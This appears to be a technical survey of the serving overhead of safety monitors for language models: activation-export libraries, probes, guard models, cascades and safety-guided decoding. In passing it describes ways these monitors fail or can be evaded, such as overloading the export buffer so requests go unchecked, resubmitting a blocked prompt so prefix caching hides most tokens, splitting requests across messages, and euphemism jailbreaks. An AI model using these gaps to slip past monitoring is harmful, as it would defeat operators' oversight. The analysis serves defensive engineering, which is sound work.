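Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured these effects in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* and presented DMI-Lib, a library that avoids most of them. They ran Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B on an H100.

An offline test ran 500 chatbot conversations through Hugging Face Transformers and exported seven sets of activations per layer. PyTorch hooks added 34.0% to 59.8% overhead, while DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8%.

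The online serving tests used vLLM and exported one activation per layer for every token. Requests arrived at random, at average rates from 1 to 256 per second. At one request per second, the early version of IBM's vLLM Hook plug-in multiplied the median time to first token by 10 to 15 and time per output token by 5 to 8. The range of 10 to 15 may be too high, because the reported times are 152 to 252 ms with the plug-in and 12 to 34 ms without it, and 252 ms is only 7.4 times 34 ms.

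DMI-Lib slowed online serving by about 6% on average under moderate load. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, time per output token rose from 7.0 to 7.3 ms. TensorRT-LLM's debugging interface, which waits for each copy to finish, took about twice as long per token as plain vLLM, though part of the gap may come from differences between the two engines.

Yu and colleagues attribute vLLM Hook's slowdown to waiting for copies and to the loss of CUDA graphs. Waiting was probably the larger cause. Chen found that graph replay saved only 3.05 ms per decode step for a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100, whereas a fivefold increase in time per token adds 18 ms even for Qwen3-4B, which took 4.5 ms per token without the plug-in.

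A smaller experiment separates the two causes. Yu and colleagues timed the prefill and a decode step of Qwen3-1.7B on 64 prompts of 128 tokens each. They also tested DMI-Lib without its GPU buffer, so it fell back on Python callbacks.

| Export method | Keeps optimised execution | Waits for copies | Added time in prefill | Added time in decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | Yes | No | 1.4% | 5.1% |
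| DMI-Lib without its buffer | No | No | 21.6% | 63.7% |
| Hugging Face's built-in export | Yes | Yes | 106.2% | 11.3% |
| PyTorch hooks | No | Yes | 114.4% | 116.7% |

Losing optimised execution slows decode the most, because each GPU operation there is short and so launch time matters. Prefill is slowed most by waiting for copies, since one pass produces activations for 8,192 tokens. The percentages would probably be lower for a larger model because its operations take longer.

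### A buffer that works inside a CUDA graph

DMI-Lib replaces the Python hook with a GPU operation that the engine can record in its graph. It works as follows:

1. Before the engine records its graphs, the developer inserts a small component, called a HookPoint, wherever the library should read an activation.
2. During the forward pass, the HookPoint copies the activation to a ring buffer in GPU memory. This is a fixed block of memory that the library fills from start to end and then reuses from the start.
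3. The GPU writes a short note with the data's position and length to a place that the CPU can check quickly.
4. A separate CPU thread looks for these notes and copies the data in batches, while the GPU continues with the model.
5. The CPU matches the data to requests and tokens, using a list that it prepared before the pass.

The buffer takes memory from the KV cache. With a 2 GB buffer, the largest batch of Qwen3-14B requests that fit on the 80 GB GPU in compiled mode fell from 124 to 116.

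Reading an activation can also change the model's output slightly. Compilers often fuse neighbouring operations, and a HookPoint between two of them forces the GPU to write out and round a value that would otherwise stay in higher precision. In tests with Qwen3-0.6B, reading the activations passed between layers left the output bit-for-bit identical, but reading queries and keys in 16-bit precision changed it.

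Copying activations in the background also adds a lag. The lag does not matter for research data, but a probe that runs on the CPU may receive an activation after the model has generated more tokens. At 7 ms per token, the model would generate seven tokens during a 50 ms lag, before the probe could stop the answer.

In ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, the same developers later compared DMI-Lib with vLLM's built-in feature for exporting activations, measuring the prefill throughput of Qwen3-4B on an A100. As the batch grew from one prompt to 32, the throughput lost to DMI-Lib fell from 14.0% to 2.7%, while the loss from vLLM's feature rose from 20.4% to 41.7%. DMI-Lib's overhead seems to be mostly fixed work per pass, which a larger batch spreads over more tokens. According to the documentation of Ko and Chen's vLLM Hook, vLLM's feature also needs a draft model for speculative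 decoding in GPU memory, which leaves less room for the KV cache.

### When the data outruns the PCIe link

A buffer can absorb a short burst, but it fills up if the GPU keeps producing data faster than the link can carry it. Sending one activation per layer rarely causes this. At 16 requests per second with ShareGPT's average conversation lengths, Llama-3.1-8B would produce about 3 GB per second, a twentieth of the link's capacity.

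Attention scores take up much more memory, because each attention head computes one for every pair of tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads in each of 32 layers, so the full score tables for a 2,048-token prompt take up 8.6 GB. Copying them would take 134 ms, four times as long as the prefill.

Yu and colleagues created such an overload with a prefill-only workload. With a small set of HookPoints, DMI-Lib's overhead was 12.9% to 31.6%. With all 325 HookPoints, including attention scores, it rose to 575% to 726%, not far below the 807% overhead of PyTorch hooks. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown.

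DMI-Lib lets the operator choose what happens when the buffer fills. By default, the model waits until there is room, so the data stay complete. Alternatively, the library can stop exporting data for some requests, either the newest or those that do not match a rule the operator chooses. In one test, this reduced the overhead from 692% to 56%.

Dropping data is reasonable for research, but it leaves gaps in a safety monitor. If the probe runs on the CPU, the server would answer the dropped requests without checking them, mostly when traffic is heaviest. An attacker might cause the overload by sending many long prompts. The operator could prioritize checking requests from suspicious users, but would first need another way to identify those users.

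The link may also have less capacity to spare than these tests suggest, because some servers use it to move KV cache between the GPU and CPU memory. The code repository *DMI* describes the library as a research preview and lists plans to schedule exports around this traffic.

### Smaller exports and a redesigned plug-in

Reading fewer layers doesn't necessarily make a tool faster. The UK AI Security Institute's vLLM-Lens was about 20% slower than plain vLLM in a test that generated 1,000 answers with OPT-30B and saved every token's activations from a single layer. DMI-Lib slowed down less while exporting every layer, though on other models and hardware. vLLM-Lens's larger slowdown probably comes from its Python hooks and from compressing the data on the CPU. It is still a large improvement for research, as its developers found it 8 times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers and 45 times as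 fast as TransformerLens.

IBM reported a much smaller overhead for a detector of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The detector measures how much attention certain heads give to the original instructions, since low attention suggests that the model is following other text instead. Ko and Chen timed Granite 3.1 8B at 1.060 seconds without detection and 1.072 seconds with it, an increase of 1%. Using a separate call to ask the same model whether the prompt contained an attack brought the total to 1.153 seconds, 9% more than without detection.

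In IBM's example configuration, the detector reads little data because it uses 41 attention heads and only the last token's query, so it needs one row of attention scores per head instead of the full table. The 1% figure may still underestimate the slowdown on a tuned server. Losing CUDA graphs during decode would normally add more than that, so the baseline may also have run in eager execution, or the answers may have been very short. The timings come from a demonstration with no stated batch size or request rate.

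Detectors that need attention scores for every token are harder to support, because fast attention code never stores these scores. Blum and colleagues modified that code to save only scores above a threshold τ. Each token's scores add up to one, so at most 1/τ scores per token can exceed the threshold, which limits the memory needed. On long prompts, saving these scores increased the time between tokens by 4.9%, while computing the scores a second time increased it by 22.7%.

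The redesign that moved steering into CUDA graphs in IBM's plug-in also changed how the plug-in reads activations. In a report dated 4 November 2026, Ko and colleagues describe fixed buffers for each layer that the engine includes in the graphs. Code outside the graph prepares each capture before a pass and collects the results afterwards. This removes one of the two causes of the slowdown that Yu and colleagues measured, so their figures of 5 to 15 times no longer apply to the default version. Ko and colleagues promise a small overhead in decode but give no measurements, so it is unclear how much faster the plug-in has become.

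### Scoring on the GPU

A safety probe can compute its score on the GPU, inside the recorded graph, and send only the result to the CPU, so it usually doesn't need to export activations. OrigaMI (Blum et al.) copies these results, typically a few bytes per request, at the end of each step, when the engine already exchanges data with the CPU to plan the next batch. The engine can then stop an answer before computing another token. A single-layer probe had among the lowest overhead of the applications tested in the paper.

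*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) measured the overhead of a probe that monitors answers as the model writes them. With 8,192-token prompts, 1,024-token answers and up to 32 requests at a time, the probe increased the time between tokens by 0.18% to 0.45%. Also running it during prefill increased the time to first token by 0.86% to 2.25%. The percentages changed little as load increased.

Two other papers timed parts of this process. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found that capturing activations from one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model added no measurable delay for one request and 0.067% for a batch of eight, but it did not time the probe itself. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) timed both capture and scoring for a probe that decides whether an agent needs a tool. This probe reads the last prompt token's activations at every layer and took 0.35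 to 0.69 ms on six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The probe took only 1.8 times as long on the largest model as on the smallest, even though its input was 11 times as large, so most of the time was probably fixed overhead.

Fixed overhead matters little if the probe runs once per prompt. If the probe ran separately after every generated token, the 0.35 ms overhead would add about 5% to the 7.0 ms that Llama-3.1-8B took per token in Yu and colleagues' tests. Building the probe into the graph should avoid most of that delay.

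A probe does not change the target model's probabilities, so the acceptance rate in speculative decoding stays the same. But the target model also computes activations for drafted tokens that the engine then rejects. A probe that keeps a running average or maximum has to leave these activations out, or it could flag an answer for words that the user never sees. The engine should therefore update the probe's stored values only after it determines which tokens to keep.

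Some probes need much more than a few thousand operations. For example, a sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a much longer list of features that are easier to interpret and that a classifier can use. Blum and colleagues found that one such autoencoder increased the time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, and that five increased it by 13.5% to 42.8%. On Llama-3.1-70B, five autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs. This left less room for the KV cache, so the server could process only about 35 requests at a time instead of 50.

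### Google's production probes

Google DeepMind's work led to the use of probes in the public version of Gemini. In the main experiments, Kramár and colleagues trained probes on activations from a single middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They estimate that running the probes costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the classifier.

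The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.04%. The paper then combines the two, so that the probe decides clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of requests passed to Flash, with 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. Anthropic also uses probes as a first stage.

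These ratios compare one classifier with another and do not include any slowdown of Gemini itself. That slowdown should be small, because the probes read one layer and only the user's input, so they need to run only during prefill. *CoRun* (2026) notes that engines commonly use CUDA graphs for decode but eager execution for prefill, because prompt lengths vary too much. A probe on the prompt can therefore run without changing the decode graphs.

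A better probe can catch attacks in long prompts without using much more compute or memory. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts, because the harmless text outweighed the harmful part. The selected probe, which averages over sliding windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, missed only 3%. It stores only a few values for the current window, so its memory use doesn't grow with the prompt.

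### Missing activations under prefix caching

When the engine finds a prefix in the cache, it skips the computation that would produce the prefix's activations. The KV cache does not store these activations, so the probe receives activations only for the tokens after the prefix.

vLLM-Omni's *Enable Prefix Caching with Hidden-State I/O (Multi-round / Service Scenarios)* (2026), a proposal from a project that extends vLLM to audio and images, gives a small example. For the same prompt, the engine returned activations for 57 tokens without prefix caching and for only 25 with it. The missing 32 tokens would fill exactly two cache blocks of 16.

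A probe that reads only the last prompt token still works, because the engine always computes that token's activations to generate the answer. Attention lets those activations carry information from the whole prompt.

A probe that combines scores from all tokens can give the same prompt different results depending on what is cached. Suppose a user sends a harmful prompt of 2,048 tokens, the probe blocks it, and the user sends it again. All but the last 16 tokens may now be in the cache, so the probe scores only those 16 and may let the prompt through. A similar problem arises when an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages, because the probe may score only the newest one.

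The gap is mostly harmless for a shared system prompt, since the operator wrote the text and doesn't need to check it for misuse. But developers should then also train the probe without those tokens, or its scores may shift whenever the cache is empty.

An operator could bypass the cache for requests that need a probe. For the 4,000-token system prompt in the previous section's example, this would add about 65 ms of prefill to each of these requests. Alternatively, the operator could store the activations too, as vLLM-Omni proposes. For Llama-3.1-8B, storing one layer adds 8 KB per token to the KV cache's 128 KB, an increase of 6%. Storing all 32 layers would triple the memory per token.

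An attention probe with a running average would need far less storage. The engine could save the probe's running values at the end of each cache block and continue from them when it reuses the block. With ten heads and two 32-bit numbers per head, this takes 80 bytes per block, compared with 2 MB for the block's keys and values. The result would be correct because vLLM reuses a block only if its tokens and all the tokens before it match. The engine would also have to record which version of the probe produced the values and discard them when the operator installs a new version.

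## Guard models that read every prompt and answer

A guard model is a separate language model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. An operator can use one with almost any model and update it without retraining the model it protects. But unlike a probe, a guard cannot use the main model's computations. Keys and values depend on a model's weights, so the guard has to process the conversation again and fill its own KV cache.

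If a service shows nothing until a guard has checked the complete answer, the user can wait seconds longer for the first word, even though the server's throughput hardly changes. Suppose a guard with 0.6 billion parameters checks the answers of a model with 32 billion. The guard performs 1.2 billion operations per token and the main model 64 billion, so reading the prompt and answer once adds about 2% to the FLOP count. For a 2,048-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the guard's arithmetic takes an H100 about 3 ms. The main model generates about 50 tokens a second on that GPU, close to the limit set by reading 64 GB of weights for each token, so the answer takes 10 seconds. The user waits those 10 seconds for the first word, which without the guard could appear after the prefill, in about 0.13 seconds.

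### Memory for a second model

The guard's weights are only 1.2 GB, but its KV cache can be large. The size of a KV cache depends on how many layers and key-value heads a model has, rather than its total number of parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and stores 256 KB per token. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers and the same number of key-value heads, so it stores 112 KB per token, or 44% as much.

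On an 80 GB GPU, the large model's weights leave 16 GB for the KV cache, enough for about 61,000 tokens. If a guard on the same GPU processes every conversation as it is generated, each token needs space in both models' caches, and only about 39,000 tokens fit. The guard adds 2% to the FLOP count but reduces the number of tokens the server can hold by 36%. Spreading the large model over two such GPUs only lowers the loss to 31%, because most of it comes from the guard's cache rather than its weights.

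A guard that reads each finished conversation only once can free its cache immediately, which limits the loss to about 9% if it checks one conversation at a time. The operator can also run the guard on a separate GPU, so that it takes no memory from the main model, but must then pay for the extra hardware and keep it busy.

### Checking before, during or after the answer

The table compares four arrangements for the same guard, prompt and answer. In all four, the service shows text only after the guard approves it.

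| What the guard checks | Tokens it reads | Delay for the user | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt, during the main model's prefill | 2,048 | None if the guard finishes first | Harm that appears only in the answer |
| The finished answer with its prompt | 2,548 | 10 seconds | Only what the guard misses |
| Chunks of 32 tokens | 2,548 if it keeps its cache, 37,108 if not | 0.64 seconds | Chunks that look harmless until later text completes them |
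| Every token | 2,548 | One guard step | Text before the first flag |

Checking the prompt in parallel adds almost no delay for the user, since the small guard needs about 2.5 ms of arithmetic while the main model's prefill takes 132 ms. When the guard blocks a prompt, the main model's prefill is wasted. A service that expects many harmful prompts could run the guard first and accept the short delay.

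A guard that checks only the finished answer has the most context, but the main model may take 10 seconds to generate an answer that the user never sees.

Checking the answer in chunks shortens the wait, but the guard has to keep its KV cache between chunks to avoid repeating work. If it starts over each time, it reads the prompt 16 times and the early parts of the answer almost as often, and its share of the FLOP count rises from 2% to 27%. GPU time would increase less, because the guard's prefill uses the hardware more efficiently than the main model's decode.

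A service can also show text immediately and have the guard check it afterward. The user notices no delay, but harmful text stays on the screen until the guard flags it. If the guard checks text in chunks of 32 tokens, up to 32 harmful tokens can appear before it begins to check them.

### Streaming guards

Many guards generate their verdict as text, which takes a decode step for every token. The generative version of Qwen3Guard, for example, produces one line for the safety level, one for the category of harm and, when checking an answer, a third for whether the model refused.

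A streaming guard replaces the written label with a small classifier on its last layer. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a matrix of 2 × 1,024 weights turns each token's final activation into a probability that the answer so far is unsafe. Each activation depends only on the text up to that token, so a single pass gives a verdict for every possible stopping point. HaloGuard 1.0 wrote its label as text, and doing so after every token would have multiplied the compute by the label's length. The new guard also has 18 recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size state from token to token instead of a growing KV cache, easing the memory problem.

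With the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, the service sends the prompt to the guard and the main model at the same time and can interrupt the conversation if the guard flags the prompt (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*). It forwards each token of the answer to the guard as soon as the main model produces it. The guard flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row.

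The two-token rule matters because a single alarm can stop an answer. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming guards, counts an answer as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. If a guard wrongly flagged one harmless token in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would stop about 5% of harmless 500-token answers. Real errors cluster, so the true rate would be lower, but longer answers still give the guard more chances to raise a false alarm.

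To test how quickly the guard reacts, Zhao and colleagues asked people to mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers. In about 86% of them, the guard's first flag fell in that sentence. The guard did worse on 569 samples that also contained the model's reasoning, detecting the unsafe content within 128 tokens in only 66.8% of cases. At 50 tokens a second, 128 tokens take 2.6 seconds to generate, so a service that shows reasoning live would have to delay it by about that long to catch even two-thirds of these cases in time.

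Zhao and colleagues put the average accuracy loss at around two points compared with the generative version. The smallest guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, loses more in some tests. On multilingual prompts, its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 74.8 to 64.4.

They also timed the two versions as answers grew longer. The generative guard reread the whole answer after every 32 tokens, while the streaming guard processed only new tokens. The streaming guard's total time grew roughly in proportion to the answer's length, and the generative guard's grew much faster. Prefix caching could close much of that gap, because the generative guard's opening instructions and the earlier text stay the same between checks. The guard would still need to process the closing instructions and write a new label each time.

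### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In early 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described two guards for Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples derived from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One guard reads the prompt. The other reads only the answer as it streams and predicts after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the service stops the stream.

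Text that the user has already seen cannot be taken back, so Sharma and colleagues checked how often harmful text gets through before the answer guard stops an answer. They took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and cut each blocked answer at the token where the guard would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17% of all attempts), the text before the cut was already harmful.

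The serving software also has to stop the stream correctly. During a public test of an earlier prototype, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. The cause was an implementation error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the guard had flagged an answer.

The paper's figure of 23.7% for inference overhead is an estimate based on prices, not a measurement of time. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and applied Anthropic's prices per token. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the protected model, then cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the basis for both guards, cost $0.80 per million input tokens. At these prices, an average exchange costs 6.7 cents without the guards, and the guards add 1.6 cents.

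About 97% of the guards' estimated cost comes from reading the prompt, because prompts were 32 times as long as answers. The estimate assumes the second guard reads each answer all at once. When answers are streamed, it reads them token by token, which takes more GPU time per token. Charging the answer tokens at Haiku's output price of $4 would raise the total to about 27%. Neither figure measures how long users waited or how many requests a server could handle.

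### A cheap first check for all traffic

Attackers later found ways around guards that see the prompt and answer separately. For example, they could ask the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that the answer looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two guards with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt. It checks new tokens in batches as the model writes them and caches the earlier text to avoid rereading it.

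The new guard needed 50% more compute than the old pair, because a Haiku-sized model now checked the answers instead of a smaller one. The guard also has to keep the prompt in memory while the main model writes the answer. At the average lengths from 2025, a prompt and its answer together have 33 times as many tokens as the answer alone. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter guard from the earlier example would need 2.3 GB of KV cache per exchange, so an 80 GB GPU with no other work could follow only about 34 exchanges at once. Exchanges whose prompts share a prefix would need less memory.

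Anthropic's next version reduced compute with a two-stage cascade like Google's, in which only suspicious exchanges reach the larger classifier. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 system for detecting objects in images. In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage model was about a third of the size of the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. The final version instead starts with a linear probe on the main model's activations, which passes on about 5.5% of traffic to a guard based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision combines both scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight.

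| System | Compute, with the older pair of guards as 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer guards | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

The last three systems had too few vulnerabilities for the test to rank them reliably. The differences in compute are much larger, but the cascade explains only part of them. Replacing the exchange classifier with an updated model and a more efficient pipeline reduced compute by a factor of three, so the first cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

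The 3.5% figure is relative to the older guards, not to the model they protect. If those guards added 23.7%, as in the 2025 estimate, the final system would add about 0.8%. This conversion is rough because Anthropic had changed both the protected model and the answer guard in the meantime.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report that it would have refused 0.05% of requests, and they give its relative compute but not its effect on latency or throughput. They consider the probe's overhead practically zero because it needs so few operations. But their best probe uses activations from every layer, and exporting that many can slow a server considerably if the software waits for each copy to finish.

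A cascade also concentrates the delay on a few requests. When the probe escalates an answer midway, the second guard has to read the whole conversation from the start. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a 19,000-token prompt takes about 0.3 seconds of arithmetic on an H100. The service can pause the stream for that time or let about 16 more tokens through. An average over all traffic would hardly show this delay, since it affects only one exchange in 18.

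### Letting the judge use the main model's cache

An operator can avoid the second set of weights by using the main model with a LoRA adapter as the guard. But an ordinary adapter changes the keys and values for the whole conversation, so the guard can't reuse the main model's cache. In the earlier example, the 32-billion-parameter model would have to read all 2,548 tokens again, which takes about 165 ms instead of the small guard's 3 ms.

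*Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) changes the adapter so that it takes effect only from the start of a short token sequence that calls the judge. Before that sequence, the model uses its normal weights, so its keys and values are the same with or without the adapter. The judge can therefore reuse the main model's cache and compute only the calling sequence and its verdict.

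If the judge checks a prompt first, the main model can also reuse the judge's cache to write its answer without a second prefill. Several judges can share one cache too, for example to look for different kinds of harm.

IBM and MIT researchers built this method into vLLM in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025). vLLM's cache fingerprints normally include the adapter's identifier, but the modified engine omits it for blocks before the calling sequence, so they match the main model's blocks. A mask then applies the adapter only to the later tokens, much as a mask can limit steering to certain rows of a batch.

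Li and colleagues timed models with 8, 70 and 123 billion parameters on one, four and eight H100s. The main model wrote 256 tokens, then an adapter wrote a 16-token evaluation. With 65,000-token prompts, the evaluation finished up to 58 times as fast as with ordinary LoRA, and its first token arrived more than 100 times as fast. The original paper reported a speed-up of up to 35 times.

Part of this gain comes from shorter queues, because ordinary LoRA's long prefills kept other requests waiting. Prefill itself was at most 45 times as fast. The gain shrinks when traffic is heavy and prompts are long, because the engine overwrites cached conversations before the judge can use them. A safety check that depends on this cache would therefore slow down when the server is busiest.

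These speed-ups apply only to the evaluation and are relative to ordinary LoRA, which few operators would choose for long conversations if a small guard were accurate enough. A 16-token verdict from the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 1 trillion operations, a third of what the 0.6-billion-parameter guard needs to read the conversation. But the verdict's 16 decode steps take about 0.32 seconds, while the guard reads the whole conversation in 3 ms. A one-token verdict would cut the wait to about 20 ms, plus the time to process the calling sequence.

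Repeated checks also take a lot of compute if verdicts are long. A 16-token verdict after every 32 tokens of the answer would add about 50% to the number of tokens the main model generates. Activated LoRA therefore suits a single check of the prompt or the finished answer, or frequent checks with one-token verdicts.

The adapter is more constrained than ordinary LoRA because it cannot change how the model processes the conversation. Greenewald and colleagues sometimes needed larger adapters to compensate, but found similar accuracy overall. Li and colleagues mention a slight loss on more complex tasks, such as those with longer outputs.

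### Engines for one-token verdicts

A guard that answers with a single token needs only prefill. *PrefillOnly* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine for this kind of work, built on top of vLLM. Its examples are recommendation, credit checks and data labelling, but a guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" follows the same pattern.

Batching helps such work much less than it helps decode. In 16-bit precision, a pass over n tokens performs n operations for each byte of weights it reads. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so a single text of about 300 tokens keeps the arithmetic units busy, whatever the size of the model. Adding a second text of the same length roughly doubles the time. Batching still helps with short chat messages and with streaming guards, which process only a few tokens per conversation at a time.

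PrefillOnly saves memory and time in other ways. A normal engine keeps the keys and values of all layers for later decode steps. A one-token request has no such steps, so PrefillOnly can discard each layer's keys and values as soon as it has computed that layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the KV cache for 100,000 tokens takes up about 12 GB across all 32 layers, but less than 0.4 GB in one layer.

In a test on an L4 GPU, discarding the cache alone made room for inputs only 1.6 times as long, because the model's temporary data also take up a lot of memory. PrefillOnly therefore also splits the text into chunks for all operations except attention, which keeps the temporary data small.

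The engine can also predict how long each request will take, because the output is always one token. It runs short requests first, accounting for how much of each prompt is already in the prefix cache, and raises a request's priority the longer it waits so that long requests are not postponed forever. In tests with three models and four hardware setups, PrefillOnly handled up to four times as many requests per second as existing engines without raising average or worst-case latency.

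A guard may gain less than this, because the largest memory savings come with inputs of tens of thousands of tokens and a small guard has more memory to spare. A streaming guard cannot discard its cache, because it needs the earlier text to judge the next token.

Du and colleagues recommend running guard models on separate GPUs. On a shared GPU, decode steps for chat users would wait for a prefill more often, which raises the time per output token. A 3 ms check would add about 15% to a 20 ms decode step, but an 8-billion-parameter guard would take about 41 ms to read the same text and triple the step's length. Splitting the guard's work into chunks would spread this delay over more steps.

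### Using the draft head as a classifier

In August 2026, Cornell Tech researchers found a way to classify text with the draft head, which many servers already run for speculative decoding. A draft head is a single extra layer, included in some recent models, that uses the main model's activations to propose the next tokens. It has its own KV cache, which covers the whole conversation.

*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) adds one to five learned vectors to the end of the conversation and runs the draft head on them. The vectors act like an instruction to classify the text, and a linear classifier reads the result. Only the vectors and the classifier need training, about 18,000 numbers for Qwen3.5-27B with five vectors. Despite its name, the method does not draft verdicts for a larger model to verify.

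The check runs only on tokens that the main model has accepted, so rejected drafts cannot trigger an alarm. The engine discards the extra keys and values afterwards, and the acceptance rate stays the same. The method may also avoid the gap that prefix caching leaves for ordinary probes. A draft head needs keys and values for the cached text to make good proposals, so an engine that stores them with the prefix gives the classifier access to the whole conversation.

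In the safety test, which used only prompts, the method classified 78.2% correctly with Qwen3.5-9B. The generative version of Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters reached 74.5%, and Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B reached 67.3%. The comparison favours the new method, because Zhang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 prompts from the same dataset but used the guards without further training. A probe modelled on Google's did slightly better than the new method, at 80.5%.

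The new classifier was still 79.0% accurate on prompts from another dataset, WildGuardMix, while the Google-style probe fell to 69.0%. Zhang and colleagues give no result for the guard models on this dataset. The Qwen3Guard report lists an F1 score of 88.9 for its 8-billion-parameter model on WildGuard's test prompts. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but the gap suggests that a full guard may still be better on unfamiliar prompts.

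Results also depend on the draft head. With MiniCPM4.1-8B, whose developers added the head after training the main model, accuracy was only 64% to 66%. The ordinary probes were little more accurate on that model, so the low accuracy may be due as much to the main model as to the head.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that each additional classifier adds less than 1% to the main model's computation, but they counted operations rather than measuring time. One check per prompt should add very little delay. If the service repeated the check every few tokens, the fixed time to launch each small operation could add more delay than the arithmetic, as it does for probes that run outside the CUDA graph.

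## Safety-guided decoding under speculative decoding

Safety-guided decoding acts when the engine chooses the next token, earlier than a guard model, which judges text the main model has already written. The method runs one or more extra models beside the main one and uses their probabilities to make refusals more likely. A jailbreak may make "Sure" the most likely first word, but words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry", usually remain among the likelier alternatives, so guidance only has to raise their probability.

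The extra models take time to run, and guidance can also lower the acceptance rate in speculative decoding.

### SafeDecoding and its two guided tokens

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an early version of this idea, paired a chat model with an "expert", a copy of the same size fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. The fine-tuning used only 36 harmful questions, with up to two refusals each, and took less than a minute.

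At each guided step, the engine runs both models on the same text and combines their results:

1. It ranks each model's tokens by probability and finds the shortest pair of equally long top lists that have at least five tokens in common. Only the shared tokens remain candidates.
2. It gives each candidate x the score p(x) + α[e(x) − p(x)], where p is the original model's probability, e is the expert's, and α is 3.
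3. With greedy decoding, it takes the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the expert gives them 0.2 and 0.7. "Sure" then scores 0.8 + 3 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −1.0, and "Sorry" scores 0.1 + 3 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 1.9, so the answer starts with "Sorry".

The original model is still needed because the expert refuses too much. On MT-Bench, a test of how well chat models follow instructions, the expert version of Vicuna-7B scored 3.46 out of 10. The original scored 6.70, and the two combined scored 6.63.

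SafeDecoding guides only the first two tokens, and the original model generates the rest. Xu and colleagues reasoned that the opening largely determines whether an answer complies with a request, and that guiding every token would be slow and make the model overcautious. Compared with ordinary decoding without a defence, they found that time per token increased by 3% for Llama2-7b-chat and 7% for Vicuna-7B. The comparison did not include speculative decoding.

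A rough calculation for the 8-billion-parameter model and H100 from the earlier examples gives overheads of similar size. The expert takes 33 ms to process the 2,048-token prompt itself and 4.8 ms to run one decode step. These 38 ms add about 7% to the time for a 100-token answer and 1.6% for a 500-token answer. Most of the delay comes before the first token, so time to first token doubles from 33 to 66 ms. Averaging latency over all tokens hides this increase.

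Guiding so few tokens also limits the protection. In 31 of 250 responses, the model refused a harmful request and then complied with it.

### SecDecoding and its two small models

*SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) replaced the large expert with two small models, an ordinary chat model and a copy of it fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. A pair of 1.5B-parameter models guided the 7B and 72B Qwen2 models, and a pair of 1B models guided the 8B and 70B Llama models.

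The method works on logits, the raw scores that a model computes before converting them to probabilities:

z′ = z + α(s − b)

Here z is the main model's logit for a token, s is the safe small model's and b is the ordinary small model's. Subtracting b removes what the small models have in common, such as their weaker general knowledge, and leaves mainly the effect of the safety training. If this training raised the logit of "Sorry" by 1 relative to "Sure", a strength α of 5 would multiply the ratio of the main model's probability of "Sorry" to its probability of "Sure" by e⁵, or about 148.

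SecDecoding recalculates the strength for every token:

α = 10 × (1 − e^(−10d)) × e^(−0.05(t − 1))

Here d measures how much the two small models' predictions differ on a fixed list of words common in refusals and agreements, and t is the token's position in the answer. On a harmless prompt the predictions mostly match, so d stays near zero and the main model runs almost unguided. At the first token, a d of 0.1 gives a strength of 6.3.

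The last factor halves the strength about every 14 tokens. Guidance ends when α falls below one millionth, which happens after about 320 tokens at the latest. By token 100, α is at most 0.07, so the engine may keep running the small models long after they stop making much difference. A cut-off at 0.01 would end guidance after about 140 tokens.

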